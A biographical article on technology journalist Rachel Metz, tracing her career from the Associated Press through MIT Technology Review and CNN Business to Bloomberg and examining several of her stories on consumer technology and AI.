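# Rachel Metz: career of a technology journalist at MIT Technology Review, CNN Business and Bloomberg

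## Consumer technology at the Associated Press and MIT Technology Review, 2007 to 2018

Rachel Metz is an American technology journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for Bloomberg News. She previously worked for the Associated Press (AP), MIT Technology Review and CNN Business. Her coverage narrowed from consumer technology to AI and virtual and augmented reality, and then to AI alone.

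| Dates | Employer | Title | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 to January 2012 | Associated Press | Technology reporter | Consumer technology companies, product reviews |
| Early 2012 to October 2018 | MIT Technology Review | Senior editor for mobile | Startups, gadgets, how people use machines |
| October 2018 to 2022 | CNN Business | Senior writer | AI, virtual reality, augmented reality |
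| Since early 2023 | Bloomberg News | AI reporter | AI |

*CNN Business hires Metz to cover tech* (Chris Roush, 2018), a notice on the business journalism website Talking Biz News, gives the exact dates for her time at the AP and her move to CNN. Two conference biographies, both titled *Rachel Metz*, give early 2023 as the date she joined Bloomberg, but RAISE Summit's lists her as "AI Reporter" and HumanX's as "Senior Technology Writer".

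The last column of the table lists Metz's beats, the subjects she was assigned to cover continuously. A reporter on a beat follows the same companies and inventions month after month and gets to know the people behind them, and her editors rely on her to notice changes. The stories she publishes can still fall well outside it. Metz's did at MIT Technology Review, and by the end of her time there, the word "mobile" in her title described her work poorly.

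### Education and early work

Roush writes that Metz graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, and that her writing has appeared in Wired and The New York Times, but he gives no dates or subjects for that writing. HumanX mentions, also without dates, her work for metropolitan newspapers, websites, magazines and a wire service, presumably the AP.

Some of this work probably came before the AP hired her. In 2025 RAISE Summit credited her with two decades in technology journalism, which would put her start around 2005, about two years before the AP job. Her freelance pieces for Wired and The Times would fit into that gap, particularly as news agencies tend not to let their staff write for competitors. This timing is inferred from round numbers, however, and some of the pieces may belong to other years. A story credited only to "Metz" in either publication may well be by Cade Metz,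 who covers AI for The Times and previously wrote for Wired.

### The Associated Press

Metz worked at the AP from March 2007 to January 2012. The first iPhone went on sale three months after she joined, and smartphones became ordinary consumer goods during her time there. She wrote in *Rachel Metz*, her MIT Technology Review staff profile, that she covered companies including Apple, Amazon and eBay at the AP and also wrote reviews.

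The AP is a news agency that supplies stories to newspapers, broadcasters and websites. The same short article may run in a small-town daily and on a national website, often with the last paragraphs cut, so an agency reporter explains each company from scratch and puts the news near the top. She also has to work quickly. A magazine editor writes for one readership and usually has more say over what to cover and how long to spend on it. She may also commission and edit other people's articles, although Metz described her own magazine job almost entirely in terms of what she wrote.

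Metz's story about an eBay advertising campaign, *EBay targets mobile users, hoping to seem hip*, is a good example of her wire work. SHOOT, a trade publication about the making of commercials, ran it with her AP byline, "Technology Writer", and its San Jose dateline. The copy on SHOOT's website is undated, but its details place it in the autumn of 2011, probably in late September or early October, a few months before she left the agency. Metz treated 2010 as the last complete year and gave eBay's age as sixteen, which the company reached in September 2011. She also wrote that the advertisements would begin on a Wednesday and roll out over eleven weeks, to coincide with the holiday shopping season. Eleven weeks before Christmas 2011 was the second week of October.

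eBay wanted people to stop thinking of it as an auction house. By then, most purchases on the site were at fixed prices, and most of the goods were new. Yet a fifth of existing users still named "auction" as the first thing that came to mind, according to Deirdre Findlay, eBay's head of consumer marketing. To present itself as an innovator, the company decided to advertise to people who shopped on their phones. This was its first big marketing effort in several years and its first campaign about mobile shopping.

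Metz then explained why eBay thought phones were worth the money. Shoppers had bought $2 billion worth of goods through mobile devices in 2010. The company had predicted the figure would double in 2011, and its vice president for mobile, Steve Yankovich, told her it would certainly pass $4 billion. People had downloaded eBay's phone and tablet apps more than 50 million times in three years. Nearly 500,000 new customers had made their first purchase on a mobile device between January and July.

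Market research had led eBay to target followers of fashion, buyers of electronics and people looking for car parts, partly because they tended to own smartphones. The company put ownership at 60 percent among fashion enthusiasts and 65 percent among electronics enthusiasts, so more than a third of each group still had no smartphone in 2011. Metz described one of the commercials, in which colleagues mock a man called Pete for bringing a pen to a meeting where everybody else has a tablet. He uses his phone to buy a tablet on eBay, and then his pen leaks over his shirt.

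Three of the four people Metz quoted or cited worked for eBay, and only eBay could have supplied the sales and customer figures. The fourth, Sucharita Mulpuru of the research firm Forrester, thought it sensible for the company to concentrate on mobile shopping, partly because the market was small and shopping on a phone was generally a bad experience. Mulpuru was not sure that the campaign would change how people saw eBay. Metz questioned the timing, since consumer confidence was at its lowest since the last recession, and asked how the company would know whether the advertisements had worked. Findlay said eBay would survey users a few weeks after the launch and again when the campaign ended. This is a fair amount of checking for a short business story, though it leaves the company's account largely intact.

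The piece hardly explains how any technology works. The phone matters because people have begun to shop on it while doing something else, and the questions are about habit and image. A few months later, Metz's job title included "mobile".

### Senior editor for mobile

Metz joined MIT Technology Review, a magazine about new technology owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in early 2012 and worked from its San Francisco office. Her title was senior editor for mobile, but she wrote in her staff profile that she covered a wide variety of startups and reviewed gadgets, work that was not particularly about phones. Roush described her subject as the ways humans and machines are connected, which was closer to her later work.

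Her last ten stories for the magazine bear him out. They ran between 2 August and 15 October 2018, and MIT Technology Review's listing shows nine of them under the heading "Humans and Technology". The tenth, on Apple becoming the first American company worth a trillion dollars, ran under "Silicon Valley" and could have come from her time at the AP. Only one of the ten was about a phone app. Eleven weeks is a small sample of a job that lasted more than six years, but by 2018 "mobile" described her work only loosely. It may have fit better in 2012, when the smartphone was newer.

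Four of the ten involved virtual reality (VR), in which a headset replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene, or augmented reality (AR), which adds computer-generated images to a view of the real world. On 8 August Metz wrote about Magic Leap, a startup that had spent years and billions of dollars of investors' money on a headset for "mixed reality", another name for AR. The headset now existed and developers could get it, and in the headline and the line beneath it she asked whether that was enough and what would happen next. Two days earlier she had covered a pair of wearable robotic arms that a second person controls through VR, which might one day help people work together at a distance.

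The other two VR stories came out within 75 minutes of each other on 26 September, the day Oculus, Facebook's VR unit, announced its Quest headset. One was a news report that the headset would cost $399 and that Oculus hoped it would bring VR to a mass public. For the other, Metz attended the company's developer conference in VR from her couch. By her own account she got eyestrain, and she could not try the new headset because only people there in person could. The two stories show how her two jobs differed. The news report could have gone out on a wire with few changes, but the conference story depends on her own experience and on readers who will enjoy the joke. It also resembles a gadget review, a form she had practised since the AP.

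Metz's story of 17 August was about employees of a company called Three Square Market who had radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips implanted in their hands. These are small tags that a nearby reader can identify by radio. Fifty employees had accepted the implants a year earlier, and the number had since risen to 80. According to the headline, the employees loved their chips. The growth matters more than the novelty because it suggests that colleagues who had watched the first group for a year were willing to follow. It is weaker evidence about people outside the company.

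On 13 October, Metz wrote about the QWERTY keyboard, which people had been typing on for 144 years. It seems an odd choice for a writer who said in her profile that she was always looking for the next big thing. She set out to explain why the layout works and what it would take for people to give it up. This is much the same question as the one about Magic Leap, except that Magic Leap needed people to find a use for a new machine, while the keyboard had kept its users even as new machines appeared.

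### Where AI already appeared

None of the ten headlines or their summaries mentions AI or machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. At least two of the stories, both about health, do mention machine learning.

The earlier one, from 12 September, was about a box that resembles a Wi-Fi router and monitors the people around it. Dina Katabi, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, invented it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Soon your doctor will be able to wirelessly track your health* (2018), the box sends a low-power wireless signal through a space the size of a one- or two-bedroom apartment, including through walls. The signal bounces off anyone inside. Every movement, even breathing, disturbs the electromagnetic field around a person, which changes the reflections. Machine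 learning then turns those reflections into measurements of breathing, heart rate, sleep and gait, without anyone having to wear a device.

Without machine learning, the device would produce only a jumble of radio echoes. Metz covered the technique in one sentence and did not explain how Katabi's group had trained the software or how often it made mistakes. The rest of her article was about what the box could do for patients. Katabi had installed it in more than 200 homes, some with healthy residents and others with people who had conditions such as Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. In one home, eight weeks of data showed a Parkinson's patient walking better from about five or six each morning, around the time he took his medication. Katabi also said that the box could identify the stages of a person's sleep at home, whereas a conventional sleep study requires a laboratory and many electrodes.

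Metz raised the concern that a device able to watch people through walls could be used to spy on them. Katabi replied that it collected data only with consent and encrypted it, and that a new user had to make a series of specific movements before tracking could begin, which would make it hard to follow someone in secret. Katabi, who invented the device, was speaking that day at the magazine's own EmTech conference and had cofounded a startup, Emerald Innovations, to sell the technology. The article is a quick report of her talk, more like a wire story than a magazine feature. It quotes only her and relies on her word for its medical claims.

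The second story, from 15 October, was much more detailed. It described an app from Mindstrong Health, a startup in Palo Alto, that recorded how patients typed, tapped and scrolled while they used their phones for other things. The app sent encrypted data to the company, which analysed it with machine learning and shared the results with patients and their clinicians. The app was based on the idea that how people used their phones mattered more than what they did on them, according to MIT Technology Review's *The smartphone app that can tell you’re depressed before you know it* (2018). Slow typing, frequent deletions or a change in how fast someone scrolled through their contacts might indicate memory problems. Typing also makes people switch attention constantly, for instance when they stop to insert a comma.

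The company's first evidence came from two studies that Paul Dagum, its founder and chief executive, had paid for before he started it. The 150 participants took standard tests of memory, attention and planning at a clinic. One decades-old test measured how easily they shifted between tasks by having them connect scattered letters and numbers in the right order. They then went home with an app that logged their swipes, taps and keystrokes in the background for a year, and came back for another round of tests. Dagum told the magazine that the phone data had predicted the test results.

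That persuaded Tom Insel, a psychiatrist who had directed the US National Institute of Mental Health for 13 years, but only after several meetings. He had been unimpressed when Dagum first presented the work in 2016 at Verily, the life sciences company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Insel later cofounded Mindstrong and compared its method to the continuous glucose monitors that people with diabetes wear.

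The headline's claim that the app can detect depression before the user is aware of it goes further than the reporting. Dagum's studies compared phone use with scores on cognitive tests, and a low score on such a test is not a diagnosis of depression. Metz wrote that predicting a patient's decline was harder, though Dagum believed the patterns in the data would become firmer as more people used the app. Srijan Sen, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Michigan, was still trying to find out whether the early warning signs existed. He was following about 2,000 first-year doctors, a group with very high rates of depression, and about 1,500 of them had agreed to run a Mindstrong keyboard app on their phones. Sen suspected that memory and speed of thought change subtly before people realise they are depressed, but he did not know how long before, or which changes would matter.

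The article includes all these reservations and warns that most people would not want their employers anywhere near data about their mental health. It is more careful than the report on Katabi's box, partly because Sen had his own study to run and less reason to promote the idea. But machine learning again gets only one sentence, between the encryption of the data and the delivery of the results. The article covers in some detail what data went into the software and who would see the results, but includes almost nothing about how the software worked.

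In both stories AI is one component of the technology, and Metz focused on the patient, the doctor and whoever else might get hold of the data. Her next job had a different emphasis. A week before the Mindstrong article appeared, Roush announced that she would start at CNN Business on 22 October, and he listed AI first among the subjects she would cover.

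## AI with virtual and augmented reality at CNN Business, 2018 to 2022

Metz joined CNN Business as a senior writer based in San Francisco. In his notice of 8 October 2018, Roush listed her subjects as artificial intelligence, virtual reality and augmented reality. The notice is the earliest known description of her job that mentions AI.

Metz had already written about VR and AR headsets at MIT Technology Review. AI was by far the broadest of her three subjects, because it is a set of techniques more than a kind of gadget, and software built with it can sort photographs, write text or fake a video. At CNN she wrote about AI itself, which in her magazine stories had been one component of a medical device.

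CNN Business wanted more coverage of this sort. Early in 2019, general manager Jason Farkas and executive editor Rich Barbieri told staff that they had hired Matt Quinn from the business site Quartz as senior tech editor in San Francisco. In the announcement, which Talking Biz News published, they said they wanted a sharper focus on technology companies and their growing influence on culture, society, politics and the economy.

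CNN also supplies its stories to other outlets, as the AP does, and local American television stations republish many of them, sometimes without the byline. Of the eight CNN stories about AI discussed below, Metz certainly wrote the four on the text generator GPT-2, the deepfake company Metaphysic, Google's LaMDA system and artists' objections to image generators. The other four ran without a byline on at least one site. She probably wrote them too, since they fit her beat and her years at CNN, but only the PimEyes story contains much evidence of who wrote it.

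### Language models

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. It could write a page by adding each predicted word to the text and predicting again. OpenAI said it would not release the full model because it feared misuse, and offered researchers a smaller version and a technical paper.

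The following week, Metz wrote *This AI is so good at writing* for CNN. The article described a model that OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages. When OpenAI's researchers typed in the start of a news report about nuclear material stolen from a train in Cincinnati, the model added the place of the theft, a research site the material had come from and a statement by a fictional US energy secretary. Metz could not try the program herself, so she relied on examples that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

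She interviewed Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and two professors who disagreed about the company's decision. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thought the decision made sense. A website had just begun producing realistic photographs of people who did not exist, and he pointed out that such faces, combined with fluent text, could make convincing fake users on social networks and review sites. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, rolled his eyes. He said similar models were already public, and anyone who wanted fake reviews could pay people very little to write them. Her eBay story for the AP had quoted one outside source, who mostly approved of the company's plan, whereas this story included both sides of the argument over whether OpenAI was being responsible or exaggerating the importance of its work.

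Google used language models for about one in ten English-language searches by Americans in late 2019 and for nearly all English searches a year later. CNN's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, published in March 2021, describes what happened when Google researchers criticised the technology.

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and within about a month the two had written a paper with several colleagues. It covered risks including the energy the models consume and the prejudices they pick up from the web. Gebru's managers told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She set conditions for staying at the company, and on 2 December she learned that she no longer worked there. She said Google had fired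 her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told employees that the authors had not allowed the required two weeks for internal review and had ignored relevant research. Gebru replied that two weeks was not a requirement. Her team had checked 140 recent papers and found that most had been approved within a day. In February Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had taken confidential documents. Mitchell thought the company was punishing her for her advocacy on race and gender and for supporting Gebru.

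CNN's reporter had seen the first messages between Gebru and Bender and had obtained an internal memo and a recording of a staff meeting. Google refused all interviews, so its side of the story comes from statements and Dean's messages to staff. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and a fourth researcher, Alex Hanna, speak at length, and the account of life inside the team is largely theirs. Doubts about Google's research are harder to attribute to one side's grievances, because Dean himself told staff that Google had to regain trust. Bender asked how far anyone should believe a paper from Google if the company could suppress inconvenient ones.

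Gebru appeared again in Metz's coverage in June 2022, after The Washington Post reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed an unreleased language model called LaMDA was sentient. *No, Google's AI is not sentient* (Metz, 2022) covered the reaction three days later. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and author, told Metz that LaMDA was a glorified version of the software that suggests the next word in a text message. Gebru called Lemoine a victim of companies that kept hinting at conscious or human-like machines. Her examples included a tweet by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, saying that large neural networks might already be "slightly conscious".

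Lemoine was not available for comment, and nobody Metz quoted agreed with him that LaMDA was sentient. The closest to agreeing was Blaise Aguera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who had written in The Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. The headline is more definite than the evidence allows. Marcus explained that the program predicts words, but concluding that it isn't conscious takes a further argument. Metz had better support for reporting that researchers overwhelmingly disagreed with Lemoine and that the industry's own talk had encouraged him.

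### Software that reads faces

Most of the people in the facial recognition stories had not chosen to use the software. Os Keyes, a transgender graduate student at the University of Washington who uses the pronoun "they", objected to programs that label every face male or female. In CNN's *AI software defines people as male or female. That's a problem*, from late 2019, Keyes feared that a surveillance system might one day raise an alarm when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom.

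Clarifai, a New York startup, told CNN it was talking to companies that ran single-sex dormitories about software that would alert a guard, who would decide whether to turn a person away. Clarifai had trained its system on more than 30 million pictures, and three people had labelled each one masculine or feminine. One of its executives said that no data existed for including transgender people and that collecting it would not be worth the cost. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM declined to comment.

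The main evidence about accuracy came from Morgan Klaus Scheuerman of the University of Colorado Boulder. He and his colleagues collected 2,450 Instagram photographs that their owners had tagged with one of seven gender labels, then ran them through services from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Clarifai.

| Photo tag | Label counted as correct | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| woman | female | 98.3% |
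| man | male | 97.6% |
| transwoman | female | 87.3% |
| transman | male | 70.5% |

Amazon's service did worst on trans men, with 61.7 percent correct. CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019) reports that such systems get transgender people wrong more than a third of the time. Of the figures CNN printed, only Amazon's result for trans men is that bad, so the news story is more exact than the university's summary. The services had no correct label for people who are neither men nor women.

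Metz also found that Woo, an Indian dating app, used Amazon's gender predictions to check whether members had stated their gender correctly. Amazon told developers not to use the predictions to judge a person's gender identity, but it listed Woo as a customer on its website.

Anyone could upload a photograph to PimEyes, a search engine for faces. The software measured the features of the face and returned pictures from around the web with similar measurements, along with the addresses where it found them. CNN's *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool — and that’s a problem*, from 2021, is written in the first person, and the details about the writer fit Metz: she had dark hair and glasses, worked on California time, had biographies on several publications' websites and had recorded videos of herself testing gadgets years before.

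To test the site, CNN paid $29.99 for a month's subscription, and Metz searched for her own face. Besides pornographic pictures of women who looked like her, the site found work portraits, her old gadget videos and a blurred photograph from a friend's wedding in 2013 that showed part of her face in profile at the edge of the frame. She had not known that anyone took it. Because a journalist's face is easy to connect to a name, she then asked a friend with a smaller online presence if she could search for his face. One of the first results came from his own website, which had his name in its address.

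PimEyes told users to search only for themselves but admitted that it could not enforce this. Rachel Thorn, a professor in Kyoto, uploaded a selfie of an acquaintance who had once worked in pornography, and the search returned pornographic images of that person. Thorn, who is transgender, also searched for herself and found photographs from before her transition, which she did not enjoy seeing.

Metz learned less about who owned the site. It gave an address in the Seychelles, and someone who signed as "PimEyes Team" answered questions by email but would not say where the staff worked. She noticed that the time stamps in the replies were nine hours ahead of California, which was consistent with Poland, where the company had started, but also with most of western and central Europe.

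### Deepfakes and image generators

Software that recognises patterns in pictures can also learn to produce new ones, including deepfakes, which are convincing false videos or recordings of real people. In CNN's *The fight to stay ahead of deepfake videos* (2019), Hany Farid of Dartmouth College explained how he hoped to catch them before the 2020 presidential election. His software studied hours of genuine footage of a politician to find expressions and movements that occur together. Barack Obama, for example, tends to frown and tilt his head down when he gives bad news. A deepfake combines mouth and head movements from different performances, so these habits no longer match.

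By Farid's own figures, the tool caught 95 percent of fakes of the people it had been trained on and passed about 95 percent of real videos as genuine. If one video in a hundred were fake, it would wrongly flag about five real ones for every fake it caught. Siwei Lyu, a former student of Farid's, also had reason for caution, because he had once found a way to spot deepfakes by their odd blinking, and within a month somebody had made one that blinked normally.

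By August 2021 deepfakes were also a business. *How a deepfake Tom Cruise on TikTok* (Metz, 2021), the most conventional business story of the eight, describes Metaphysic, a company that used deepfakes to make advertisements and restore old film. Its founder had become famous for videos of a fake Tom Cruise doing coin tricks and eating a lollipop.

A year later, anyone could make pictures with AI by typing a description. The London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, in August 2022. That autumn, for *These artists found out their work was used to train AI*, Metz tested it with Erin Hanson, a landscape painter whose work had helped train it. Metz asked the program for pictures in Hanson's style, which uses thick, bright strokes, and showed them to her over Zoom. Hanson thought one definitely looked like hers. She then helped write a longer prompt and said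 she would hang one of the results on her wall.

The test shows that the program could imitate Hanson well enough to impress her, but not whether it had copied any particular painting. Stable Diffusion was trained on images paired with written descriptions, from an enormous collection that the German nonprofit LAION had gathered from the web. Two programmers had made about 12 million of the training images searchable and found 3,854 of Hanson's among them. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, told Metz that art made up far less than 0.1 percent of the data, though in a set of billions of images that could still mean a great many paintings.

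The artists she interviewed wanted different things. Hanson was willing to let companies train on her work if they paid her, even fractions of a penny. Daniel Danger, an illustrator, wanted his pictures removed from the training data, and wondered why a client would pay him $1,000 for one image when the software could produce a thousand for free. Removing his pictures would not have helped him much, since the model had already learned from them. Zahr Said, a law professor at the University of Washington, sympathised with the artists but thought that requiring a licence for every image would make machine learning impossible. In her view, even a large effect on artists' incomes would not necessarily mean their copyright had been infringed.

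### People, companies and headsets

Most of these stories are about what AI does, or might do, to people. Prices and funding come up mainly as background, and Metaphysic is the only company whose business is the main subject. The GPT-2 and Google stories still center on managers' decisions, and the reporters pressed Clarifai and PimEyes about whom they would sell to. These eight stories are a small part of four years' work, though, and any reporter would have looked for harm in facial recognition and deepfakes. Her routine coverage may have focused more on business.

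It is also hard to tell how much she still wrote about VR and AR. All eight stories are about AI, so the lack of headsets in them means little. HumanX says in its biography that her CNN work focused on AI and virtual reality, and doesn't mention augmented reality. Roush listed all three subjects again when she left, but he repeated much of his 2018 notice almost word for word, so he may have copied the list. She still tried things herself, as she had in her gadget reviews, including Stable Diffusion and almost certainly PimEyes.

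### The layoff

Roush (2022) reported in *CNN tech reporter Metz among those laid off* on 1 December 2022 that CNN had cut Metz's job. Metz wrote on Twitter that when she started, CNN had promised her a massive expansion of its technology reporting team, particularly in the San Francisco Bay Area. She wrote that the opposite had happened and that it had "been awful to see a great team shrink".

In the 2019 staff announcement that Talking Biz News published, Farkas and Barbieri called the San Francisco office "our growing West Coast bureau", and they were adding a senior editor to it. They gave no target for the number of reporters, and Metz gave no figures for the decline. The announcement and Metz's account can both be true if the bureau grew at first and shrank later.

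OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-2, on 30 November, the day before Roush's notice, though the two events were unrelated.

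## AI companies at Bloomberg News, since 2023

Talking Biz News reported on 14 February 2023 that Bloomberg News had hired Metz to cover artificial intelligence. Roush's notices about her job at CNN had listed VR and AR alongside AI, but this one listed only AI. AI had become business news by then. That month Google began testing a rival to ChatGPT, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

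The notice gives no start date, but Metz was working at Bloomberg by 14 March, when it published her story on the launch of Claude, a chatbot from the startup Anthropic. The story is her earliest known byline there.

RAISE Summit wrote in her 2025 speaker biography that she had focused on AI "for the past seven years". That period starts in 2018 and includes all her time at CNN.

### Claude and the word "hallucinate"

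*New ChatGPT Challenger Emerges With 'Claude'* (Metz, 2023) is mostly a product announcement. Anthropic, started in 2021 by former OpenAI leaders including the siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei, was now letting businesses apply to build Claude into their own products. Metz also reported that Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and that Google had put almost $400 million into Anthropic. Bloomberg attributed the Google figure to one unnamed person.

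Metz tried Claude herself, as she had tried gadgets and image generators before, asking it for nicknames for a daughter and then for a son. Claude suggested sweet pea, princess and angel for the girl, and champ, buddy and tiger for the boy. When she questioned the lists, it responded that they "fell into some gender stereotypes". The reply seemed to fit Anthropic's promotion of Claude as the more cautious chatbot. Julie Carpenter, a research scientist at California Polytechnic State University, pointed out that Claude had mentioned the bias only because Metz asked, and that many people would accept the first answer. One exchange is weak evidence about a chatbot, but it gave Carpenter something specific to criticise in a story that otherwise relied heavily on Anthropic.

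Dario Amodei told Metz that all such models, including Claude, "sometimes hallucinate". *AI doesn't hallucinate* (2023), a Bloomberg newsletter published three weeks later, criticized the word. It identifies its writer only as "Rachel in San Francisco", who is almost certainly Metz. Bloomberg Law ran the same text on 3 April under the headline *OpenAI, Microsoft Blame AI 'Hallucinations' for Chatbot Errors*.

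She argued that people hallucinate, and perhaps some animals do, but computers "use math to make things up". She thought the metaphor misled readers into imagining a mind that sometimes goes wrong, when chatbots do not understand what they write. She also thought it excused companies that had rushed out products despite the risk of misinformation. Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at Hugging Face, a company that makes and hosts AI models, told her that the word has something almost mystical about it and does not necessarily sound as bad as "mistake". OpenAI had used variations of the term 35 times in a technical paper, while conceding in a footnote that it might give people the wrong idea of how a model learns.

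Her point about responsibility is stronger than her point about minds, since people talk about a computer's memory without supposing that it remembers the way a person does. Both points are opinion, and she kept them out of the Claude story, where the word appears only in Amodei's quotation.

### The range of the beat

Bloomberg, like the AP, syndicates its stories to other outlets. Fortune's author page for Metz lists 30 of her stories published between July 2023 and August 2026, with bylines such as "By Rachel Metz and Bloomberg". Insurance Journal, a trade publication, has run at least six. The dates below are when these two outlets published the stories, sometimes a day after Bloomberg did.

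| Subject | Date | Story | Byline shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and money | 19 November 2023 | Talks on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI reach an impasse | Emily Chang, Edward Ludlow, Dina Bass |
| Control and money | 23 March 2024 | Emad Mostaque leaves Stability AI | Mark Bergen |
| Control and money | 14 February 2025 | OpenAI's board rejects Elon Musk's bid | Shirin Ghaffary |
| Control and money | 15 August 2026 | Anthropic's quarterly revenue passes $11.5 billion | Bailey Lipschultz |
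| Products | 13 February 2024 | ChatGPT starts to remember personal details | – |
| Products | 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases its o1 model | – |
| Harm and law | 27 January 2024 | ElevenLabs bans an account over a fake recording of Joe Biden | Margi Murphy, Mark Bergen |
| Harm and law | 26 November 2025 | OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame for a teenager's suicide | – |
| Harm and law | 12 December 2025 | A lawsuit blames ChatGPT for a murder-suicide | Madlin Mekelburg |
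| Safety and government | 29 February 2024 | Microsoft and a former Google chief back a startup that wants AI to work as people intend | – |
| Safety and government | 27 June 2026 | The US clears Anthropic's Mythos 5 for some users | Josh Wingrove |

All 30 of the Fortune stories concern AI. Even the one about Anguilla, a small Caribbean island, was about its internet domain, .ai, from which it expected to earn up to $30 million. Seventeen of the stories are about OpenAI or its chief executive, Altman.

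However, Fortune takes only some of the stories Bloomberg offers, choosing them for business readers. Four of the six Metz stories at Insurance Journal are missing from Fortune's author page for her, including all three about the harm ChatGPT may have done to its users. The page is good evidence that Metz wrote the stories it lists, but it doesn't reliably show how she divided her time.

Seventeen stories also carry the names of other Bloomberg reporters. Metz was one of four reporters named on the story of 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman. Outsiders cannot tell who found out what, so it would be wrong to credit Metz alone with anything in it. Ten days later, she was the only Bloomberg reporter named on the story that Altman was officially back.

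Metz continued to cover the struggle over OpenAI. Musk, one of the company's founders, sued it in early 2024, and Fortune ran three of her stories about the company's response in six days. The last covered OpenAI's release of emails showing that Musk had once backed its plans to become a for-profit business and insisted that it raise billions. Metz and Biz Carson later found in a filing that OpenAI paid Altman $76,001 in 2023. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Altman replied "no thank you", and the board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

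At CNN, Metz had written about how Stability AI's image generator might affect artists. In November 2023, at Bloomberg, she and Bergen reported that the company was looking for a buyer while investors pressed its chief executive, Mostaque, to resign. He had left by March 2024.

Metz still wrote about people harmed by AI, but now often through court cases. At CNN she had looked for people whom facial recognition mislabelled or exposed. In September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was encouraged by a talk with Altman about the harm chatbots might do. Two months later OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old. The Connecticut murder-suicide lawsuit named both OpenAI and Microsoft as defendants. Reporters can learn a family's allegations and, later, the company's denial from the filings in such cases, but the filings don't establish what the chatbot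 did to the person who died.

### Reasoning models

On 9 July 2024 OpenAI executives showed employees a five-level scale for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), computers that can do most tasks better than people. Bloomberg broke the story two days later. TechCentral, a South African website that republished it, credits "Agency Staff" at the top but "Rachel Metz, with Shirin Ghaffary" at the end. "With" in a byline usually marks a smaller contribution, so this was mainly Metz's story.

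| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days acting for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with new inventions |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

The executives said OpenAI was at level 1 and on the verge of level 2. An OpenAI spokesman confirmed this, along with the scale and the meeting. Only one part of the story relied on an unnamed source, who told Bloomberg that the company's leaders had also demonstrated a research project in which GPT-4 seemed to show human-like reasoning. Asked about the project, the spokesman said only that OpenAI was always testing new capabilities.

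OpenAI had little reason to mind the report, since it planned to show the scale to investors anyway and the story presented the company as close to an advance. Metz added that AGI did not exist, that OpenAI might revise the levels, and that researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed their own five levels the previous November. She quoted no outside expert on whether the scale made sense.

Other journalists then wrote about OpenAI's scale. Sharon Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed that it did not include AGI. The omission could matter commercially, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* suggested that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI, and pointed out that neither OpenAI's scale nor DeepMind's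 considered AI acting on its own initiative.

Two months later Metz reported the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Earlier models had replied almost at once, while o1 took longer to compute an answer, which made it better at science, mathematics and programming. Another part of the July story was out of date by 2026, when OpenAI was using its own agents to build products. Metz discussed the agents with Srinivas Narayanan, an OpenAI executive, at the HumanX conference that year.

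Reasoning also uses more electricity. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) describes a study by the AI Energy Score project that measured how much more. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce led the research. They ran 40 openly available models on the same hardware with the same 1,000 prompts, which ranged from who won a particular Super Bowl to complex mathematics. A program called CodeCarbon tracked the energy used.

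On average, models used 30 times as much with reasoning as without it, largely because they generated far more text. The increase varied widely between models.

| Model | Less reasoning (watt-hours) | More reasoning (watt-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, slimmed-down version | 50 (off) | 7,626 (on) | about 150 |
| Microsoft Phi 4, a reasoning version | about 18 (off) | 9,462 (on) | about 530 |
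| OpenAI gpt-oss, largest version | 5,313 (low) | 8,504 (high) | 1.6 |

The OpenAI ratio looks modest partly because it compares two levels of reasoning, not reasoning switched on and off. Luccioni advised choosing a model that suits the task, since many questions do not need reasoning.

The table follows Fortune's copy of the story, and readers elsewhere got different numbers. Bloomberg Government's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), dated 4 December, gives the average as 100 times. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (2025), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, gives the same average and lists the DeepSeek model as needing 308,186 watt-hours with reasoning on. That is more than 30 times as high as any other figure in the story, and one error of that size could have inflated the average too. Fortune published late in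 the afternoon of 5 December. Most likely somebody found a mistake and Bloomberg revised its text before Fortune took it. Neither The Star nor Fortune gave readers a correction notice, and The Star credited only Bloomberg, without naming who wrote the story.

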